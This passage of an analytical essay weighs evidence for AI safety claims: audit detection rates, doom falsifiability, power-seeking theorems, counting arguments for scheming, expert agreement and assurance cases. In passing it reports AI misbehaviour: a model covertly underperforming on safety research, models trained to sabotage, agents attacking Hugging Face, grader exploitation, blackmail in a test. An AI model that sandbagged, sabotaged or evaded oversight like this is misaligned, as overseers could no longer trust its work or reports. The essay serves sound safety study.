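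The results measure how well a method detects planted problems, not whether any new model is safe. To draw a conclusion about a new model, an auditor also needs the method's false alarm rate. Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit have a harmful objective, and the method detects it in 58% of those models. If the method never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the probability of a harmful objective from 10% to about 4.5%. If it flags half of harmless models, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 8.5%, and being flagged raises it only to about 11%.

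A false-alarm rate of one half is realistic for some methods. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a model with no planted quirk. In 49% of attempts with one prompt and 53% with another, it correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark cannot measure false alarms in this way, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

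Planted problems may also differ from those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the problems they planted may be easier to find, while Taylor and colleagues think that deliberate training may make sandbagging harder to detect. A real audit can also provide evidence if someone later finds problems it missed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

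### Are predictions of catastrophe falsifiable?

Some critics also demand falsifiable claims from people who predict that AI will cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI goals that nobody intended, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this theory functionally unfalsifiable in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, because they published the essay through Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin it by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

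Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence, not for an example of one, which would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could make a colleague's homemade cookies look like evidence of a plot to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in a test and antisemitic outbursts, but Barnett and colleagues consider these human failings rather than signs of alien goals. The investor Marc Andreessen has made a broader version of this criticism. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, he considers claims without testable hypotheses to be religious speculation and holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

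By Herley's reasoning, the prediction that a superintelligent AI will eventually kill everyone is unfalsifiable because it has no deadline. The opposite claim, that it never will, is falsifiable, but only by the catastrophe itself. Falsifiability therefore gives no reason to believe one claim more than the other. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the processes behind such a risk, whether or not the risk is real. Judgements about what is testable can also change. Herley and van Oorschot recall that Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, once wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory and later took it back.

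One reply to the charge is that the theory has testable consequences for weaker systems. For example, it suggests that capable agents will break out of confinement when this helps them reach a goal. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, fits that prediction. But OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off its usual safeguards, so the attack is weaker evidence about what they would do otherwise. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that developers will notice problems in successive versions and correct them.

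A test would be more useful if the two sides expected different results. They disagree about whether training produces the motives that developers intend, and researchers can study this on a small scale. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models to sabotage Anthropic's work and behave normally elsewhere. The models mostly did so, but they also sabotaged some unrelated programming tasks whose format resembled the training data. This result gives each side some support. In a stronger test, both sides would first predict how such errors will change as models become more capable.

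Some defences of the theory make it harder to test. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, an online reply, suggests that AIs are unlikely to try to escape or take over unless they know that they can. This may be true, but it means the predicted behaviour is expected mainly from systems that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one try, because methods that work on weak systems must keep working once an AI is strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so that developers can learn from failures. Observations during such a period could count against either side only if each states its predictions beforehand.

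Another reply is that the burden of proof depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above one in 1,000, even if the buyer is almost certain the loss will never happen. Acting on a prediction can therefore require much less evidence than believing it, which Andreessen overlooks when he demands extraordinary proof.

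But the calculation needs a probability. Without one, anybody who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify any precaution, and Herley's argument shows that no observation would justify dropping it. People who predict a catastrophe should therefore explain where their probability comes from and what evidence would lower it. Developers must also give evidence that their systems are safe, because a critic's failure to prove that a system is dangerous is not evidence of its safety.

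## How far can intuitive arguments about advanced AI be trusted?

Nobody can test an AI system far more capable than any that exists, so people argue about such systems from analogy and plausibility. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction of extinction with "vague theoretical arguments" and lengthy parables. Reassuring arguments often have no better support. Someone who expects developers to notice every serious problem in time is also relying on intuition about how things usually go. An informal argument can still have a precise claim, stated assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. Arguments for danger and for safety should both meet that standard.

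### The security mindset

Yudkowsky argues that people who design advanced AI should adopt the security mindset of people who design ciphers. Unlike a bridge builder, who looks for one design that stands up, a cipher designer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of. She therefore assumes that every new idea, including her own, is flawed until it has withstood a long and determined attack.

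Cryptographers have good reason to distrust their intuitions. The German cipher machine Enigma, for example, acquired a part called the reflector, which sent the current for each letter back through the rotors a second time. This greatly helped codebreakers because it meant that the machine never encrypted a letter as itself, even though the more complicated scrambling made the cipher seem harder to break.

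In Yudkowsky's view, AI designers face a similar strain even if nobody is hostile, because a capable system that searches for high-scoring actions will find the ones its designers overlooked. His example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Scientific laws do compress data, but the AI could score far more by producing a long stream of zeros, encrypting it so that it looked random, and then revealing the key. Data that had seemed impossible to compress would then shrink to almost nothing.

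Yudkowsky concludes that designers should fix even flaws that seem too exotic to matter. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA would fix it, because the flaw shows that something is wrong with the design. He also thinks designers should rely mainly on building an AI whose goals do not lead it to do harm, since he doubts anyone could reliably confine a system much smarter than people.

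### Is a neural network an adversary?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI researcher Pope (2023) replies that machine learning is not much like security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from training on two different tasks to get a model that does both. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or a serious security flaw. Larger models also tend to be more robust, whereas larger software systems usually give attackers more to exploit.

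These examples show that networks tolerate many changes that aren't designed to do damage. Similarly, a checksum works well against noise on a line but fails against an adversary. Pope accepts that users attack models and that a clever prompt could defeat the safeguards ChatGPT had at the time.

Pope's main objection is that training an AI's values involves no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon becomes nearly useless, because attackers concentrate on the other 1%. But he considers a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, since the training process does not search for ways around it. He adds that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but that an AI which might exist in future cannot interfere with research today.

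The contrast is real, but "99% of the time" needs a more exact meaning. If developers use the method on 100 models and the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one has bad values. Whether that is nearly good enough depends on how much harm one such model can do.

Training can also find flaws, in a sense, without anyone directing it to, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

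Developers now also use existing models to help with safety research, so a misaligned model could influence the training of its successors. Several groups had been checking whether models would sabotage such work, and an earlier UK study by Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the worry had seemed rather silly and paranoid until a model was doing something of the kind. This weakens Pope's assumption that the adversary arrives only after the values are in place, though it does not show that every training run contains an adversary.

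### Evolution and parenting

Both sides of the debate over AI danger draw analogies to other cases of learning. Evolution shaped humans to seek foods such as gazelle meat, yet people today seek ice cream. A common argument for danger is that an AI that behaves well in training may similarly pursue something else once it is in use.

Pope argues that this analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. Evolution acts on the genome, which he likens to the code that runs a training process. What a person learns is stored in the brain's connections, which correspond to a network's weights. Someone who likes ice cream has eaten it and enjoyed it, so her taste is what we would expect from her own learning. Ancient and modern humans are like two networks trained on different data, which we would expect to differ more than a single network does between two uses.

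If Pope is right, the history of human diets gives little reason to expect a trained AI's behaviour to change in use. Developers who argue that the behaviour will stay the same still need evidence about AI systems themselves, because the history of diets doesn't support that conclusion either.

Pope's own analogy has a similar weakness. He says that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values, and that children are our one example of powerful general intelligences acquiring values. A commenter on his essay replied that some habits of the security mindset do help in raising intelligent, independent children. A good curriculum, for instance, uses carefully chosen examples so that pupils reliably infer the correct rule and not a similar wrong one. More basically, children already have human brains, and nobody knows how much of their parents' success depends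 on that.

### A theorem about power

Another common intuition is that an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it could not pursue that goal once shut down. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between end states B, C and D. Each end state has a different reward, and the agent always takes the route to the highest one. If someone assigns the four rewards at random, all 24 arrangements are equally likely. A has the highest reward in six of them, and B, C or D has it in the other 18, so the agent goes right with probability 18/24 = 3/4.

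If A stands for shutdown and the other end states stand for things the agent could do while running, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. With 99 end states behind the right door, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal would be 99%.

The general theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. It concerns all the versions of that function produced by swapping rewards between states. If the larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller set, at least as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues call keeping more options open a form of seeking power.

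The proof makes the assumptions easy to find. It applies to agents that choose optimally, and it gives equal weight to the swapped versions of a reward function, which is not how developers choose rewards. If training makes A the best end state in 95% of the cases where a user asks the agent to stop, the agent goes left in 95% of them, however many rooms are behind the other door. The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. If the agent can shut down in three ways that its reward function distinguishes, there are three end states on each side, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

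In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rational choice favours actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later. He did not find such a bias for the other items on a well-known list by Nick Bostrom, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

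An agent can also have a large bias towards an action and still be unlikely to take it. Suppose one door leads to three end states, and each of 97 other doors leads to one. With random rewards, the agent is three times as likely to choose the first door as any other, but it does so only 3% of the time.

David Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He is largely concerned with the gap between the results and the conclusion people draw from them. An agent that prefers three end states to one has kept its options open, but concluding that an AI would permanently disempower humanity requires further premises about what it wants, what it can do and why nobody stops it.

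Later theorems address part of this criticism. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They instead require that changing some setting, such as which object the agent is rewarded for, can redirect the agent towards many different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's training. If training leaves open how the agent values new situations, the same counting argument can be applied to those situations, and under simplifying assumptions the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

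This version is closer to a real developer's problem, but it depends on how much of a network's behavior training leaves undetermined, and on what the network does in those cases. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that trained agents are rarely optimal and that they had not proved a superintelligent AI would seek power. As with Lindell's proof about Bluetooth, the mathematics can be correct while the argument about the real system lacks its most important premise.

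### Counting schemers

A "schemer" is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which includes a counting argument. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones.

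| | Carlsmith on scheming | Belrose and Pope's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to score well in training | Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions |
| Second premise | Schemers can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals | Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data |
| Interim conclusion | There are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers | There are more networks that overfit than networks that generalise |
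| Conclusion | Other things being equal, expect training to produce a schemer | Other things being equal, expect training to produce a network that overfits |

The conclusion about overfitting is false. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now has to label 100 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit the training examples, the network would do no better than chance on the new photographs. Real networks do far better, so training does not pick at random in this way.

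Belrose and Pope therefore reject the step from "there are more of them" to "training will probably find one". That step needs a reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely, and the answer depends on how one divides them up, as with the three ways of shutting down.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the parallel is flawed because it relies on counting functions rather than settings of a network's weights. Many settings can compute the same function, and simple functions generally have more settings than complicated ones, so counting settings helps to explain why networks generalise. Whether it favours schemers depends on how simply a network can represent a schemer's goal and reasoning, compared with the goal its developers intended, and nobody has measured this.

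Carlsmith had put more trust in a looser version of his argument. In this version, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is further reason to think that training avoids them all. The parallel with overfitting weakens this version less because its conclusion is more modest. With overfitting, there is such a reason, because networks have a long record of generalising. But "substantial weight" is vague, and a critic could use the same form of argument for any outcome that can come about in many ways.

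Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train capable, goal-directed models that understood their own situation. Belrose and Pope suggested 0.1% or less, partly because they doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate part that training could fill with almost any goal. Refuting the counting argument is not enough to justify so low an estimate, because scheming could be likely even if that argument for it fails.

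Neither number follows from counting. The covert underperformance that Mowshowitz describes is more relevant because it was observed in a trained model, and it makes an estimate of 0.1% harder to defend for deception in general. But scheming requires a particular motive, and a model may covertly underperform for other reasons.

### How reliable is expert judgement?

When an argument leaves such a gap, developers often turn to experienced people, whose record in machine learning is uneven. Pope recalls that experts in statistical learning theory commonly expected, for theoretical reasons, that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything else, but this prediction was wrong.

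In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion.

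Agreement says something about accuracy if each pair has a right answer. Suppose two researchers each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability p, an agreement rate of 53% corresponds to p = 62%, and a rate of 68% to p = 80%. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

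Recordings of the discussions show where the disagreements came from. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Researchers can quickly correct a misreading through discussion, but they can settle a disagreement about how a technique will generalise only by running experiments.

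For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time, even though these are relatively clear cases.

The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about five percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have had some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but that score was still well below the estimate for human researchers. Some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals.

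A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, and that the models had too little information because they could not search the web. More time might improve both groups' judgments. The study also measures which research people prefer, and a researcher with poor taste in projects may still be good at finding mistakes in a safety argument.

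Judgement looks much better where experiments give a clear answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open problems in AI research and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they designed. It measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, though Mowshowitz mentions serious criticisms of the test and the possibility that some of its content had leaked.

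Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuition in regular environments where they can learn from feedback. Chess players and nurses get such feedback. Someone who judges whether a superintelligent AI would be safe has never seen one succeed or fail. Their confidence may come from long experience with weaker systems, but nobody has been able to check how well that experience transfers.

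### What one plausible story can do

Even an unreliable intuition can be useful to a critic. Suppose a reviewer of the retailer's agent thinks there is only a 5% chance that a customer could get somebody else's address by asking the agent to repeat the last address it updated. The test is still worth running because it takes only a minute, and if the agent reveals another customer's address, that refutes the claim that it never leaks a record. Nobody needs to trust the reviewer's judgement, because the result is valid evidence regardless of why she thought of the request.

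The retailer has to rule out every way something could leak, so it cannot support its claim in the same way, by describing one plausible course of events. Dismissing possible leaks one at a time is weak support, even if each dismissal is reasonable. If the retailer considers 20 possible leaks and is 95% sure that each is impossible, and the judgements are independent, there is only about a 36% chance that it is right about all of them, and that figure doesn't account for leaks nobody thought of.

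Detailed predictions of catastrophe also become less likely with each uncertain step they require. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) breaks the argument into six steps, gives them probabilities between 40% and 95%, and multiplies them to get about 5% by 2070. Each probability is a judgement, but readers who disagree can say which one they would change. A story without such numbers may seem more likely with each added detail, even though every detail has to be true. Such a story can justify a check that takes little effort, but a burdensome precaution also needs an estimate of probability.

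An argument can exclude many stories at once if they all depend on the same condition. The reviewer's request, like any other trick with words, can reveal another customer's address only if the model has access to it. The permission layer denies that access, so the retailer can reject all these stories without listing them, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Nobody has found a comparable barrier against misleading advice or against a model that conceals its aims, so in those cases the argument for safety still depends on someone's judgement that the remaining stories are unlikely.

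## How does an assurance case combine proof, tests and judgement?

A developer can seldom support a whole safety claim with one kind of evidence. In an assurance case, the developer splits the claim into smaller ones and supports each with the evidence that suits it best. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted such cases in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount, and the makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later did the same. UK regulators generally set goals rather than detailed rules, so a plant's operator has to argue that its plant meets those goals. The usual goal is a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

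### The parts of a case

Engineers usually draw a case as a diagram. By 2014, three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six kinds of element. The retailer could use them for its customer-service agent like this:

| Element | Purpose | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to support | The agent is acceptably safe for answering questions about orders |
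| Context | The system, the setting and the meaning of terms | A named model behind the permission layer, serving customers who have logged in |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Treat each kind of harm separately |
| Justification | The reason for choosing that strategy | Each kind of harm needs different evidence |
| Assumption | A premise without support in the case | Only the customer controls the account |
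| Solution | A reference to evidence | The proof, the test log and an expert panel's report |

Suppose the context defines "acceptably safe" by three smaller goals:

1. No message contains information from another customer's record.
2. The agent misstates a price or refund in fewer than one session in 1,000.
3. The agent cannot cause any other serious harm in this use.

The first goal rests on the proof about the permission layer, which holds whatever the model writes. The second rests on 3,000 random test sessions without an error, which gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the error rate by the 3/n rule. The third rests on the judgement of a panel that reviewed the shop's products and five years of complaints. If all three goals are true, the top goal follows by definition.

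The retailer has used proof for the harm it could not undo. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a nuclear example of why this is sensible. Some people fear that a power station could explode like an atomic bomb. Engineers could answer them much more convincingly by pointing out that the core does not contain enough fissile material for such an explosion than by arguing that the probability of a melting core forming an explosive arrangement is tiny.

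A proof covers only part of what an assurance case must cover. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment to writing the assurance case. They report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to build what the safety requirements specified. The failures came earlier, when engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote a requirement that did not deal with it. Before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore criticise Guaranteed Safe AI for explicitly covering only three of the eight steps. It leaves out the search for hazards and the check that the specification deals with them all.

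### Looking for defeaters

A reviewer of the retailer's case should look for defeaters in every branch, including the one with the proof.

| Branch | Defeater | Can the retailer answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A programmer has since let the agent attach files, which the proof did not cover | Yes. The retailer can extend the proof to attachments, and rerun it after every later change |
| Tests | The test questions may not resemble what customers ask | Partly. The retailer can use past enquiries and keep checking live sessions, but a new product may bring new questions |
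| Judgement | The panel may have missed a serious harm | Only one harm at a time |

A reviewer might notice, for example, that the shop sells cleaning products. A customer could ask whether two of them are safe to mix, and a wrong answer could lead to poisonous fumes. The retailer can deal with much of this risk by using ordinary code to check the order records and send anyone who has ordered such products to human staff. But the panel missed the problem, so the reviewer has more reason to think it missed others.

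Bloomfield and Rushby, who also wrote the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, make handling defeaters central to their method. Before a case is finished, the developer must either refute each defeater with a separate argument and evidence or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developer answered it.

The effect of an unanswered defeater depends on its type. An exploratory defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the possibility that the test questions were unrealistic. If it goes unanswered, Barrett and colleagues mark the claim as unsupported. An exact defeater is an assertion that the claim is false, for instance because the agent misstated refunds in 20 of yesterday's 1,000 sessions. If it goes unanswered, they mark the claim as false.

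### Weighing the evidence

Assurance 2.0 recommends making each step deductive, so the developer states any condition the step needs as a side-claim that reviewers can examine. The retailer defined its terms so that the three smaller goals together imply the top goal, and that step therefore needs no side-claim. The step from the test log to the error rate needs a side-claim for each assumption behind the 3/n rule.

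Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what testers measured from what the developer wants to conclude. "We ran 3,000 sessions and found no errors" is a measured claim. "The error rate is below one in 1,000" is a useful claim. To judge how well the evidence E supports the useful claim C, they recommend measures such as this one, due to the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose the agent either never misstates a refund or does so in one session in 1,000. A run of 3,000 clean sessions is certain in the first case and has a probability of about 5% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. With only 100 clean sessions, the ratio is about 1.1, which hardly distinguishes the two cases. If a faulty grader passes every answer, the ratio is exactly 1 however many sessions the retailer runs, so the clean results are consistent with the claim that the agent never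 misstates a refund but give no reason to believe it.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for a finished argument that gives "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. The retailer may come close to this for the permission layer, but not for the panel's list of harms, because one more overlooked product would change the conclusion. It has to accept that doubt as a residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough.

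### Should confidence be a number?

An easy way to score a case is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, written x|y, where the developer has resolved x of y defeaters. The retailer's three branches would score 1|3 if the retailer had resolved only the defeater about attachments. The measure does not show how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The retailer could raise its score from 1|3 to 98|100 by listing and resolving 97 trivial defeaters, even though either of the two still unresolved might be fatal to the case.

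Another approach is to estimate the probability that each claim is true and combine the estimates. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident in the proof branch, 95% in the tests and 90% in the panel's judgement. If the three are independent, the confidence in the top claim is the product:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 85%

If the doubts may be related, the reviewers can add them up instead. Doubts of 1%, 5% and 10% total 16%, so the confidence is at least 84%.

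Bloomfield and Rushby once used both formulas but no longer recommend them for general use. They explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the results become very low in any large case. With 100 claims at 99% each, the product is 37%, and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence. Adding evidence can also lower the result. If the retailer commissions a second review of the panel's list, and the reviewers are 90% confident in that too, multiplying by another 0.9 lowers the total from 85% to 76%. A second review should raise confidence, and if either review would be enough on its own and their errors were independent, the doubt about that branch would fall from 10% to 1%.

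Their new method therefore treats claims differently depending on whether they cover different circumstances or support the same conclusion in different ways. Reviewers still have to judge how independent the evidence is, because two panels with the same training may overlook the same harms.

Other researchers distrust this use of numbers. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published counterexamples to several earlier methods, and critics worry that numbers make judgements look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method avoids these counterexamples, and they describe disasters that support each side. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after managers relied on numerical estimates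 that understated the risk, even though engineers were seriously worried about its rubber seals in cold weather.

The most defensible use of these numbers is to compare the parts of one case. Under the sum of doubts, raising confidence in the retailer's tests from 95% to 99% would raise the total from 84% to 88%, while raising confidence in the panel's judgement from 90% to 99% would raise it to 93%. The retailer should therefore work next on the search for harms, even if nobody believes the 84% figure. High numbers cannot make a bad argument sound, and *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends calculating them only for cases that reviewers have already found logically sound.

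### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had escaped and reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. Of the hazards it had listed, BAE Systems left about 40% "open" and a further 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger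 from the duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The open hazards were, in effect, unanswered defeaters. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, nobody could have called the case finished while they remained. But such a rule helps only if somebody enforces it, because people who are sure of the answer can also dismiss a defeater without investigating it. Thirty years of flying was evidence too, but weak evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot surface.

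Feakins and colleagues call such an exercise "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change the attitude of the people who write them. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's original proponents meant it to replace the safety case, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Still, a second team assigned to argue that the system is dangerous would have no reason to assume that it is "safe anyway". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend explicit counter-cases for this purpose.

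### Four arguments about advanced AI

The retailer's agent has a narrow job. A developer of a general-purpose model has to consider misuse by millions of people and, increasingly, harmful actions by the model itself. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. Applied to the danger that a model might carry out a cyberattack, they are:

- **Inability:** the model could not carry out the attack even without safeguards.
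- **Control:** the safeguards around the model would stop the attack.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could carry out the attack, but it consistently behaves well and would not.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that the developer has good reason to trust judge that the model is safe.

Inability is the easiest of the four to test, but the argument fails once the model gains the ability. A developer must then rely on safeguards or on the model's motives. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses debate to argue for one form of trustworthiness.

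*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case, in which the developer sets "red lines" (abilities the model must not have) and provides evidence that the model lacks them. The paper does not claim that the sketch would be sound even for near-term systems.

### From a cyber risk to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI present a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and work down to claims that a test can support. They don't put a number on the top claim because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk.

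| Step | What the developer claims | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Known types of attack pose no unacceptable risk, and the developer will detect and respond to new types | Harm may come faster than the response, and withdrawing a product is costly |
| Risk model | The model cannot help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Some methods of attack are secret |
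| Proxy task | People's scores on two sets of hacking puzzles show whether they could do this | Testers under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that the model fails |
| Test result | With the model's help, scores stay below the apprentice level | The testers may have made mistakes |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Some attackers may have better training data than the testers |

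The puzzles are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can score them. To set the threshold, the testers need to know how people do without the model. Suppose apprentices using only a search engine solve 12 of 30 puzzles, and non-experts solve 3. If the threshold is 12 and non-experts with the model solve 7, the result supports the claim. If they solve 13 after the testers give the model better tools, the result refutes it. Goemans and colleagues recommend a more cautious threshold, perhaps 9 instead of 12 here, because real attackers may find even better tools.

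They also recommend testing "easy" risk models first, reasoning that an AI model too weak for a basic attack is unlikely to enable an advanced one. This inductive step may fail because AI models can do some things that experts find hard while failing at things that beginners find easy.

Two of the side-claims have no evidence. One is that the developer has considered every relevant feature of the puzzles. The other is that poor technique and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons why a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues leave both as assumptions and say that judging whether such lists are complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases. The retailer's panel also had to judge whether its list of harms was complete, but for a much simpler system.

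Feakins and colleagues found a gap higher up. The claim about new types of attack rests directly on three pieces of evidence, with no argument connecting them to it: monitoring, a plan for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Such an argument would have to include the premise that the developer will notice a new attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm. The template's own defeater about fast-moving harm directly challenges that missing premise.

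In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that no release of a language model had led to a new type of cyberattack, and that current models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance. Both statements are now outdated, given the covert underperformance on safety research tasks and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. A developer of such agents could still fill in the template, but doing so honestly would show that the inability claim is false. The template remains useful for weaker models and for dangerous abilities that models may still lack, such as some biological ones.

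### Too late and too narrow?

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise this whole line of research, arguing that AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice behind it. If they are right, the success of safety cases in aviation is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

Part of the criticism concerns timing. In other industries, engineers start the safety case with the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. Clymer and colleagues focus on whether to deploy a finished model for a stated period. By then, the developer has chosen the training data and methods, and the case can do little to improve them. Feakins and colleagues would have the developer start much earlier, for example by asking whether to remove information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data. They also object to separate cases for separate stages of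 development, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

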